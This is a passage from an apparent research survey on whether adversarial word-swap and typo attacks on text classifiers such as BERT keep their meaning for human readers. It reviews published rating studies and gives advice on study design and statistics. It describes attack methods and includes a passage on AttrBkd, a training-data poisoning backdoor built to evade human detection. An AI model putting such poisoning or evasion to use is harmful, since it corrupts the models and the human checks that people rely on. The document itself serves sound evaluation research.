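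Some of the retuned attack's successes are questionable too. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that it often changed only the form of a verb and left the sentence ungrammatical. When they put wrong verb forms into 1,039 correct news items, about 4.4 per item, the grammar checker LanguageTool reported only about one error per item. Forms of the same verb have very similar vectors, so a high similarity cut-off favours edits that the grammar checker tends to miss. These edits usually leave the meaning clear, which fits the improved ratings.

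### Why so many substitutes are wrong

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people whether individual word swaps kept their meaning. The swaps came from four attacks on news items and Yelp reviews. For each attack, Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 within a short excerpt of the text. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning survives) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

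| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearby word vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for the position | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for the position | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE did worst. They choose substitutes much as BeamAttack does, so the new word fits the sentence but may be an antonym of the original. BAE requires a high similarity score for the whole sentence, but this evidently did not prevent antonyms.

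PWWS's word swaps were rated nearly as good as TextFooler's when the words were shown alone, but their ratings fell sharply in context. Chiang and Lee found a likely reason. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores which sense is meant. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would be a fair substitute. But PWWS may also choose "urge", which is a synonym only when "recommend" means to push for something.

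Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text, while 75.4% were synonyms for another of its senses. Most of the rest were different forms of the same word. A program decided which sense each word had, and no readers checked the result, so the exact shares are uncertain. They are consistent with the ratings from Hauser and colleagues' workers, who accepted 13% of PWWS's swaps in context.

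Few of TextFooler's candidate replacements are dictionary synonyms. Chiang and Lee listed the 30 words with the nearest vectors to each word that TextFooler had changed. On average, about one of the 30 was a WordNet synonym in any sense, and about 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the same word. These figures overstate the problem, because the attack filters its candidates and WordNet does not list every acceptable substitute. Still, the workers accepted only about a quarter of the swaps that TextFooler actually made.

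Hauser and colleagues go further and estimate that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. If v is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, the share of valid attacks is roughly

Σ p(i) × vⁱ

With v = 0.24, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over the number of words TextFooler changes, the rate is about 4%.

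The formula assumes that the quality of each swap is independent of the others, but good swaps may cluster in texts that are easy to reword. In the extreme case, a quarter of the texts would contain only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, and about a quarter of the attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate of invalid attacks is too low, since readers are less likely to accept several changes together than any one alone. The workers never saw whole altered texts, so the figure of 96% to 99% is an extrapolation, and their ratings of single swaps are much firmer evidence.

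Their paper also describes a loophole in the version of TextFooler that they ran. The attack compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so a text could change a lot through small steps that each passed the check. When they made it compare every version with the original and kept the same cut-offs, its success rate was 25.0% on news items and 49.2% on Yelp reviews, down from 88.8% and 91.4% without any sentence check. The check had made almost no difference when it used the previous version.

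### Whether readers still give the same label

Poor synonyms matter less if readers only have to give the altered text the same label as the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the broadest independent test of this, with 378 participants and nine word-level attacks. The attacks targeted classifiers trained on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and short film reviews. Each participant labelled five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same text.

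Participants gave the dataset's label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class, but participants also chose a different label for 11% of the originals, so the edits account for the remaining 17 points.

How many labels changed depends on what the edits did. Suppose they reversed the true label in a share q of the texts, and readers disagreed with the true label 11.22% of the time as before. Readers would then match the old label at a rate of

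0.8878 × (1 − q) + 0.1122 × q

Setting this equal to 0.7186 gives q ≈ 22%. If the edits instead made some texts so confusing that readers guessed, about 44% of the texts would have to be affected to produce the same drop.

Results differed greatly between attacks, which the average doesn't show. Readers later saw altered texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The final column shows these ratings.

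| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correctly labelled | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Word vectors | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Word vectors | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA, a faster genetic attack | Word vectors | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | Dictionary of units of meaning | 63.5% | 1.99 |
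| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| Unedited texts | – | 88.8% | – |

The four attacks that use word vectors all scored within five points of the unedited texts, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any of them. These attacks use vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart. In Chiang and Lee's lists of candidate words, the vectors produced no antonyms, whereas BERT produced a few. Even a few antonyms matter, because they are often the swaps that change the classifier's answer.

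For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than guessing between positive and negative. With CLARE, the reason seems to be that its edits produce readable sentences with a different meaning. Participants rated its texts the second clearest of the nine, but gave them the joint lowest score for preserving meaning. Asthana and colleagues give examples of the same fault in BAE, which changed "dissatisfied with the movie" to "satisfied" and "it never manages" to "it still manages".

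The study's design limits how far these figures apply. No text had more than 50 words, so the results may not hold for long reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues also deliberately included texts with a wide range of edit rates, so the sample contains more heavy edits than an attack normally makes. About three quarters of the answers about TextFooler were for texts in which it had changed more than a fifth of the words. In its own paper, TextFooler changed an average of about 17% of the words in short reviews when it attacked BERT. IGA and FGA never change more than a fifth of the words, which gave them an advantage on clarity but may not have helped them much on labels, since readers labelled heavily and lightly edited texts about equally well.

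The participants' command of English made little difference either. People with limited working proficiency gave the expected label to 72.4% of the altered texts, and native speakers to 70.7%. This result is useful because most of the reading experiments left out second-language readers, but it covers word swaps and not misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded typos because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them, but they did not test either reason on their participants.

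### Word swaps made by people

People might choose better substitutes than programs do because they understand the text. For *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues asked 43 Mechanical Turk workers to fool a classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar. The workers could see which words influenced the classifier most and how its answer changed after each attempt. Four programs attacked the same 170 reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of every version from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating with the original label.

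| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Sentiment kept when the attack succeeded | Sentiment kept when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | one text only |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | no failures |

People did worst, with valid attacks on about 28% of the reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. These figures are the success rate multiplied by the share of reviews that kept their sentiment. People may have done worse partly because they persisted less. In successful attacks that kept the sentiment, they queried the classifier about 11 times on average, while TextFooler queried it about 515 times. A person running out of patience may settle for a word that changes the classification.

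In the last two columns, successful edits kept the sentiment less often than failed ones for all three attackers with enough failures to compare, and the gap was wide for human attackers. This bias is expected if changing a review's opinion is one way to fool a classifier. The two groups of reviews may also have differed before editing, since a classifier's prediction is presumably easier to flip on ambivalent reviews.

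BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of these IMDB reviews, but readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study matched the label on only 55.4% of its short texts. The greater length of the IMDB reviews probably explains much of the difference. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest". Out of context, that reverses the opinion, but raters who read the whole review gave it 1 out of 5, the most negative score.

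### Typos and word swaps under the same test

None of these studies had readers label misspelled texts. Asthana and colleagues covered both misspellings and word swaps in TCAB, their collection of attacks on classifiers of sentiment and abusive language. They selected up to 30 altered texts for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews, for a total of 5,581 texts. As before, a neutral median rating counted as losing the original label, except for tweets originally labelled neutral.

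The table shows the percentage of labels preserved. The collection contains two versions of TextBugger and two of the genetic attack.

| Attack | Main kind of edit | Climate tweets | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews | Hatebase tweets | Wikipedia comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi (the 2019 typo attack) | Characters | 57 | 61 | 50 | 84 | 78 | 79 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 48 | 58 | 80 | 87 | 84 | 84 |
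| HotFlip | Characters | 54 | 51 | 45 | 77 | 83 | 81 |
| VIPER | Characters | 53 | 54 | 35 | 82 | 87 | 80 |
| TextBugger (TextAttack version) | Mixed | 54 | 67 | 56 | 79 | 89 | 85 |
| TextBugger (OpenAttack version) | Mixed | 57 | 50 | 46 | 77 | 88 | 83 |
| TextFooler | Words | 54 | 43 | 41 | 82 | 74 | 80 |
| BAE | Words | 48 | 31 | 45 | 78 | 79 | 74 |
| Genetic | Words | 58 | 47 | 53 | 84 | 81 | 84 |
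| Faster genetic | Words | 44 | 48 | 57 | 74 | 79 | 82 |
| IGA | Words | 53 | 62 | – | 84 | – | 83 |
| PSO | Words | 52 | 52 | 49 | 81 | 73 | 78 |

Overall, 67.6% of the labels stayed the same after the attacks. The kind of text affected this rate far more than the kind of edit did. About 81% of abusive comments kept their label, but only about 50% of texts labelled by sentiment did. Most abusive comments presumably stay abusive when an attack disguises one insult, whereas the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word.

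On short film reviews, typos preserved labels slightly more often than word swaps, by 56% to 54%, when we compare only the attacks that worked through the larger pool of texts. The gap is wider when all the attacks are included. The four character-level attacks then averaged 56% against 47% for the six word-level attacks, and the 2019 typo attack beat TextFooler by 18 points. But the attacks in this wider comparison did not all start from the same texts. The published success rates and counts imply about 95,000 attempts on short reviews with the typo attack and about 6,000 with TextFooler.

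The abuse datasets allow a fairer comparison because every attack was applied to roughly the same texts. Character attacks preserved more labels in all three, but only by about three points on average, which could be due to chance. Each figure in the table is based on at most 90 texts and could easily be off by eight to ten points, so the ranking of individual attacks is unreliable.

People read misspelled words well, so one might expect stronger support for typos than this. But the result doesn't show that typos and word swaps do equal harm. Ordinary disagreement and neutral ratings may explain many of the lost labels, whatever the edit, and in the abuse datasets the rest of the comment usually determined the label. Both problems would hide any real difference between the two kinds of edit.

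### Whether readers suspect a machine

Readers can usually tell that something is wrong with a text after a word-level attack. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. In Morris and colleagues' earlier study of TextFooler on short film reviews, workers suspected 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals. Participants in both studies were told to look for alterations, so an ordinary reader would probably notice fewer. The retuned version of TextFooler was harder to spot: workers sorting real reviews from altered ones were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the original version and 50% for guessing.

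Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study were much more likely to suspect an altered text when they found its meaning unclear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest, which is close to the rate for unedited texts.

In *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) asked readers to rate texts from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They used a scale because a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a slightly odd text from an obviously machine-made one. They tested the 2019 typo attack and three word-level attacks. The degree of suspicion also seemed to vary in the votes that Morris and colleagues had collected earlier. Seven of ten judges suspected a review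 of a film "restrained by its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", but only five suspected a review that said the director "can't suppose how intolerable the character is".

### Why the results for TextFooler differ

TextFooler appears in all these studies, and its results range from excellent to poor. Much of this variation disappears when the results for labels and meaning are considered separately. The table also gives the meaning ratings on a common scale from 0 (the lowest possible answer) to 1 (the highest).

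| Study | Texts | What readers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Short film reviews | Label | Same for both versions in 92% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Label | 85.9% correct, against 88.8% for unedited texts |
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDB reviews | Sentiment | Kept in 93% |
| Asthana and colleagues | Short and IMDB film reviews | Sentiment, with neutral counted as lost | Kept in 43% and 41% |
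| Jin and colleagues | Short film reviews | Whether the sentences are similar | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Film and Yelp reviews | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 of 5 (0.57) |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Whether the text preserves the meaning | 2.47 of 4 (0.49) |
| Hauser and colleagues | Single swaps in context | Whether the change preserves the meaning | 3.47 of 7 (0.41) |

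Two of the three independent studies broadly support the TextFooler paper's finding that its edits usually leave people's labels unchanged. Jin and colleagues compared people's labels for the original and edited versions of a sentence and found 92% agreement. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared people's labels with the dataset's, so their figures aren't directly comparable with that 92%. They found 85.9% agreement for edited texts and 88.8% for unedited ones, a loss of about three points. With a sample of 192 answers, the true loss could be as large as eight or nine points.

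The figures from Asthana and colleagues conflict with the higher ones from the other two studies. They found that 41% of IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler kept their sentiment, while Mozes and colleagues found that 93% did. Different scoring must explain part of this gap, since Mozes and colleagues left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. The classifiers and raters also differed. The higher figures deserve more weight because both of those studies also tested their readers on unedited texts and found good agreement with the official labels.

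The three independent studies agree fairly well about meaning, and they contradict the original paper. Jin and colleagues asked readers whether two sentences were similar, and Morris and colleagues argue that people readily say yes when most of the words match. When asked about meaning instead, readers gave ratings that averaged near the middle of the scale.

Whether TextFooler reveals a weakness in BERT therefore depends on what an edit has to preserve. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of short film reviews. Even if one in ten of those edits had reversed the true label, which is a pessimistic reading of Dyrmishi and colleagues' data, BERT would still have been wrong on about 78% of the reviews. When the average judge had to agree that the edits preserved the meaning, the attack succeeded on 10.6%. Morris and colleagues conclude from such results that models are relatively robust to synonym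 attacks. That holds for careful rewording, but BERT also failed on many clumsy sentences whose sentiment people could still recognise.

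## How to design a study of whether readers still understand

Besides the question researchers ask, a study's result depends on choices such as which texts readers see and how many people read each one. Several common choices make edits look less harmful than they are.

### Which texts to show

To correct an attack's success rate, researchers need a random sample of the edits that fooled the model. A second sample, of failed edits, helps show whether the attack tends to succeed by changing what the text says.

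The sample should reflect what the attack normally produces. Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped altered texts by the share of words changed, in steps of five percentage points, and drew up to 50 from each group for each attack. This is a good way to study heavy editing, but averaging over the sample doesn't show how well readers understand the attack's typical output. If readers get the label right for 95% of lightly edited texts and 75% of heavily edited ones, a sample with equal numbers of each gives 85%. But if the attack edits nine in ten texts lightly, the correct figure is 93%. Researchers can recover it by weighting each group by how often the attack produces such texts.

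Readers must also label unedited texts as a control. These should ideally be the originals of the altered texts, because reviews whose predicted label an attack can flip may be more ambiguous than average. Nobody should read both versions of a text before labelling it, so researchers can make two lists and give each reader one. The first list has the odd-numbered texts altered and the even-numbered ones intact, and the second has the reverse. Dyrmishi and colleagues also kept the versions apart, by using the originals of different texts as their control, but one set of texts may have been harder than the other by chance.

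### One version or both

Few people can read "magltheuansr" unaided, but anyone who has just seen the word "manslaughter" will recognise it. Psychologists call this priming, and in masked-priming experiments, showing a string for just a twentieth of a second sped up recognition. Readers who see the original first don't have to work out what the altered text says. They only have to accept that it could be the same text, so almost any misspelling will pass. Telling readers the original label has a similar effect, since someone who knows a review was positive will look for praise.

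With word swaps, hiding the original causes a different problem, because somebody who reads only "an immoral film" cannot know that the critic wrote "immortal". Readers therefore need both versions to judge whether the meaning has survived. But seeing both probably makes them stricter, because they notice small changes that would not have bothered them in the altered text alone. This is especially likely when the display highlights every difference, as in the study by Morris and colleagues.

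A study should show readers the altered text alone when asking about its label or content, and reveal the original afterwards. Dyrmishi and colleagues' questionnaire followed this order.

### How to word the question

Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made "Semantic Similarity" form, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues advise against using it for synonym attacks, because two sentences can be similar without meaning the same thing. Readers could reasonably call "The hotel is near the beach" and "The hotel is nowhere near the beach" similar, since they share a topic and nearly all their words, even though the change does not preserve the meaning. Readers asked about similarity can choose what to compare, while asking whether the changes preserve the meaning directs them to the altered words and their effect.

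No team asked the same readers both questions about the same texts, so we don't know how much of the gap between the TextFooler paper's similarity score and the later ratings comes from how the questions were worded.

Badly matched questions can also confuse the researchers. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants first saw a text alone and said whether it respected the rules of grammar. Later they saw an altered text with its original and said whether the edit had introduced errors, so "yes" was a good sign in the first task and a bad sign in the second. According to the paper, BERT-Attack had the lowest error rate of the nine attacks when readers saw the text alone (23.7%) but the highest when they saw both versions (55.4%). CLARE went from the highest (53.8%) to the lowest (16.4%). The researchers were also surprised that readers were more suspicious of texts in which they had found no errors.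 A simple explanation for all these results, which the paper does not discuss, is that the researchers counted "yes" as an error in the first task.

### Guessing and the "cannot tell" option

With only two labels to choose from, a reader who can make nothing of a text will still pick the right one half the time. Small drops in accuracy can therefore hide larger losses of understanding. Let a be readers' accuracy on readable texts, u the share of texts that have become unreadable and k the number of possible labels. If readers guess on the unreadable texts, their overall accuracy is

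a(1 − u) + u/k

Suppose readers correctly label 96% of readable reviews as positive or negative, but only 92% of altered ones. If a share u of the altered reviews has become unreadable and readers guess at random on those, then 0.96 − 0.46u = 0.92, so u is about 9%, or one review in eleven. With four labels, such as news topics, the same drop would mean that 5.6% of the texts had become unreadable. If the edits had instead left every review readable but reversed the sentiment of some, reversing about 4% would explain the drop.

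A "cannot tell" option helps distinguish these cases. If 9 of 100 reviews are unreadable, readers who must choose a label should get about 92 right and 8 wrong, while readers who can decline should get about 87 right and 4 wrong, and decline the other 9. Some people will also use the option for reviews that are readable but ambiguous, so it has to be available for the unedited texts too. Researchers should report these answers separately instead of counting them as lost labels, as Asthana and colleagues did with neutral ratings.

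"Unreadable" in this calculation means that the text gives the reader no clue to its label, so a review with one illegible word may still count as readable.

### Time limits

Typos slow people down, so a time limit can make slow reading look like a failure to understand. At the speeds Rayner and colleagues measured in students, a 20-word review takes just under five seconds to read normally, and more than seven when the longer words have letters swapped at the beginning. A five-second limit would cut off many readers of the altered review before the end, even if they could have understood every word.

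Unlimited time has the opposite drawback, because paid participants may puzzle over a word that an ordinary reader would skip. Unless the study concerns a setting with its own pace, such as a moderator checking hundreds of comments an hour or a student reading one exam question, the simplest design is to set no limit, record how long each answer takes and compare the times for altered and original texts. If readers take longer on the altered texts but answer just as accurately, the edits made reading harder but did not prevent understanding.

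### Separate tasks for label, meaning and detection

One of the better designs comes from *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*. The paper presents AttrBkd, an attack that plants reworded texts in a classifier's training data. To escape notice, the planted texts need labels that fit and must not look strange to people who check the data. Seven students, all native speakers of English with no other role in the project, did three tasks in a fixed order:

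1. **Label.** They read 220 short reviews one by one, 20 from each of ten attacks and 20 unedited, and marked each as positive, negative or unclear.
2. **Meaning.** They saw an original review with ten altered versions and rated each version from 1 to 5, once for similarity of meaning and once for similarity of grammar and style.
3. **Detection.** They looked at pages with ten altered and ten clean reviews and picked out the ones that seemed wrong.

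If the students had rated only meaning, two of the attacks would have seemed about equal. One is an older attack that inserts "I watch this 3D movie" at a random point in a review. The students gave its texts 3.27 for meaning, close to the 3.32 they gave the matching version of AttrBkd. But the sentiment they saw agreed with the attached label for only 69% of the older attack's texts, compared with 100% of AttrBkd's. In the detection task, they overlooked 22% of the older attack's texts and 72% of AttrBkd's.

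The researchers put detection last on purpose, so that the earlier tasks would teach the students what altered texts look like. The detection scores therefore come from prepared readers, and casual readers would probably miss more altered texts. If detection had come first, the students might have still been looking for signs of tampering when they labelled the reviews.

A study of typos would need to change the step in which GPT-3.5 corrected the reviews' capitals and spacing before the students saw them. The researchers told it not to change any words and then checked every text, but a language model could easily correct the typos too.

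The label task also covered fewer texts than it appears to, because the researchers excluded texts with missing answers. The students' majority label was right for 92.9% of the unedited reviews, which must mean 13 out of 14 if there were 20 or fewer. The 95% interval for that result runs from about 69% to 99%, so the control is weak evidence of how well the students labelled normal text.

### Who reads

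The readers should resemble the people whose understanding is in question. A study of insults in coded spelling should recruit members of the forum, and a study of exam questions should recruit students, including those with dyslexia or a different first language. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that command of English made little difference to the labels participants gave but did affect their other answers. Participants with professional proficiency were best at recognising altered texts (64.6%, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% for the other two groups). Native speakers rated meaning as less well preserved than people with limited proficiency did.

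Many researchers recruit readers through websites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where some workers now pass their tasks to a chatbot. This could ruin a study of typos, because a chatbot may silently correct "beuatiful" and return the right label or, in a retyping test, a perfectly spelled sentence. The researchers would then count that answer as evidence that a human understood the text.

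Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated how common this is by running a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected a worker of using a language model if the worker admitted it, pasted in an answer to every open question, or both copied text out of the survey and pasted outside text into it. This test flagged 8% of 50 workers on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Most of the Mechanical Turk studies described so far came out before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and so avoided the problem, but a researcher who repeated them there today might not be measuring human reading.

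These figures are for written answers, while labelling a review takes one click. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67.4% of the suspected users answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tested all answered it correctly, so many of these workers were probably clicking without reading. Random clicks lower the scores for both altered and original texts, which narrows the gap between them. If the edits lower attentive readers' scores by 10 points and 30% of the workers click at random, the study will find a loss of only 7 points. Answers from chatbots that are unaffected by typos also narrow the gap, so both kinds of bad data make the edits look less harmful than they are.

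Precautions against workers using AI help only partly. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers to avoid AI, they suspected none of them of using it, though the drop from four to none could be luck. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of workers gave irrelevant or minimal answers, and at least 27.5% may have used a language model anyway. Showing the text as an image prevents simple copying, but a worker can still give a chatbot a screenshot.

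Completion time is also an unreliable sign of language-model use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language-model use, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six for the other participants.

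For typos, a few dozen people in a supervised room may therefore provide better evidence than hundreds online. Online studies can at least include attention checks, but these should use clear, unaltered texts. A check with altered texts would exclude people who cannot read them, whom the study needs to count. LEGIT's quality check may have excluded such people.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

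A small study can find no statistically significant difference between readers' accuracy on altered and original texts even when the edits do considerable harm. By convention, a difference is significant if the probability of one at least as large would be below 5% if the edits had no effect. Researchers often conclude that the edits did no harm because they found no significant difference.

Suppose readers label 96 of 100 original reviews correctly and 90 of 100 altered ones. If the alterations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time, so it is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. But the 90% confidence interval for the loss runs from almost nothing to about 12 points, which would be enough to matter. Dyrmishi and colleagues set their threshold at 1%, which makes a test even more likely to miss a real loss. This is a reason for caution about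 the four attacks that passed their test.

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a loss in understanding is small. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger difference in each direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. A study of altered text needs only the test that rules out a larger loss, because a gain is not a concern.

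Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because researchers can always find one that fits afterward. The right margin depends on the claim. It must be much narrower for an attack that seldom succeeds than for one that fools the model on most texts.

### How many texts

The margin largely determines the size of the study. Suppose readers' true accuracy is 96% on both altered and original texts, and the researchers want an 80% chance of showing that any loss is smaller than a margin d. This chance is the study's power. With a one-sided 5% test, the number of independent texts they need in each group is approximately

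n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 / d²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% test and the 0.842 from the 80% power. A margin of 5 points requires about 190 texts per group, and a margin of 2 points about 1,190. If the true loss is one point, showing that it is under 5 takes about 330 texts per group. A study with 50 per group, like the 2019 check, would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing that the loss is under 5 points, even if the typos did no harm.

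Using the same texts in both groups can reduce these numbers, because an ambiguous review tends to cause errors in both versions. If readers get one version right and the other wrong on only 4% of texts, about 100 pairs are enough for the 5-point margin.

Researchers can't reach 190 by having five people read each of 38 texts. If one person misreads a review because "gripping" has become "griping", the next person is likely to misread it too, so the second answer adds little. With m readings per text and a correlation ρ between answers to the same text, N readings are worth about

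N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 190 readings are worth only about 63.

Answers from the same reader are related too, since a careless or unusually skilled person affects the results for every text they see. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) describes simulated studies with 100 documents, three judgements of each summary, and between 3 and 75 judges in total. Statistical power dropped sharply when only a few people did all the judging. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar effect. When its simulations accounted for the same people rating many items, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 for one dataset and from 40 to 100 for another.

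Typical studies are much smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined experiments from a major language-technology conference in which people rated the output of two systems. Of these experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. Card and colleagues then simulated studies with three workers, 100 items and ratings that varied as much as in most of the datasets they examined. These studies could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Card and colleagues recommend analysing the results with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much texts and readers vary as well as the effect of interest.

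### How many readers per text

To estimate how often edits mislead people, it is usually better to add more texts than more readers per text. To identify which particular edits mislead people, each text needs several readers. Researchers often combine these readers' answers by majority vote, but this changes what the study measures. Suppose a third of all readers misunderstand a certain review. The majority label will be correct 74% of the time with a panel of three and 86% of the time with a panel of nine. A larger panel therefore makes the review more likely to be counted as undamaged, even though a third of readers still misunderstand it. A paper that reports majority labels should also report the accuracy of individual readers.

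### Measuring agreement

Two readers will sometimes give the same answer by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two readers answer two yes-or-no questions about the same 100 altered reviews. On each question, they agree about 90 reviews, and each reader says "yes" for five of the other ten.

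| Question | Both say yes | Both say no | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Does the edit keep the meaning? | 90 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

On the question about meaning, each reader says "yes" 95% of the time. By chance, they would both say "yes" on 0.95 × 0.95 of the reviews and both say "no" on 0.05 × 0.05, so they would agree on 90.5%. Their actual agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is just below zero.

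Kappa will often be low with mild attacks, where "yes" is nearly always the right answer. Even if the readers were careful, the study then has no evidence that they would recognise a damaged text, because they never agreed on one. Researchers can fix this by adding some texts whose meaning they have deliberately changed and checking that readers reject them.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works with more than two readers, missing answers and rating scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, it gives almost the same values as kappa.

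Raters with similar raw agreement can have quite different kappas. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), where people graded search results for engineering documents, one pair of raters agreed on 76.7% of items and had a kappa of 0.51, while another pair agreed on 77.2% and had a kappa of 0.36. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found similar kappas despite different raw agreement when they checked their own coding of research papers. Their coders agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions and 69% of multiple-choice ones, but kappa was 0.51 and 0.52, because chance agreement is lower when there are more answers to choose from. A paper should therefore report raw agreement and how many times readers chose each answer, along with kappa or alpha.

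High agreement doesn't make the answers right, either, since every reader may misread the same edit in the same way.

### What a paper should report

Other researchers can judge or repeat a study only if they know these details, and papers often leave them out. Of the experiments Card and colleagues examined, 34% did not state the number of ratings per item and 28% did not state the number of workers. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 such details, giving credit for any mention. Only about half included the guidelines for readers, and calculations of statistical power were extremely rare. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) is part of a project in which many laboratories repeat one another's human evaluations. It describes widespread trouble reproducing results and lists vague criteria, untrained readers and poorly chosen panels among the flaws of such evaluations.

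*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a general template that covers, among other things, the number and kind of readers and the study's statistical power. A study of adversarial text should report at least the following:

- **Texts:** the attack and its settings, the model it targeted, how the researchers drew the sample, whether it includes failed edits, and how much of each text changed.
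- **Controls:** readers' results on unedited texts, whether these are the originals of the altered texts, and results on any deliberately damaged texts.
- **Display:** whether readers saw one version or both, in what order, with or without highlighting, and in what font or image format.
- **Preparation:** any cleaning of the texts before readers saw them, especially by software that could correct typos.
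- **Question:** the exact instructions, wording and answer options, including any "cannot tell" option and how the researchers counted it.
- **Order and time:** the sequence of tasks, any time limit, and how long readers took.
- **Readers:** how many took part, where the researchers found them, their command of the language, their pay, and what they knew about the edits.
- **Data quality:** attention checks, measures against the use of language models, and the number of readers and answers excluded for each reason.
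- **Size:** the number of texts, the number of readers per text and texts per reader, and the margin and power calculation that the researchers settled on before they began.
- **Results:** the accuracy of individual readers as well as any majority vote, with a confidence interval for the difference between altered and original texts that allows for repeated readings.
- **Agreement:** raw agreement, the count of each answer, and kappa or alpha, separately for altered and original texts.
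- **Data:** every altered text with its original and each reader's anonymous answers, so that others can look at the failures themselves.

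## Automatic scores and language models as substitutes for readers

Readers can check a sample of an attack's finished texts, but they are too slow to check every edit during the search. The genetic search that Morris and colleagues tested tried about 4,400 versions of each short film review. At ten seconds per version, one person would need about six years of full-time work to read all the versions of 1,000 reviews. Attacks therefore use automatic constraints to filter edits, and researchers often run the same programs afterwards to measure the quality of the texts that pass.

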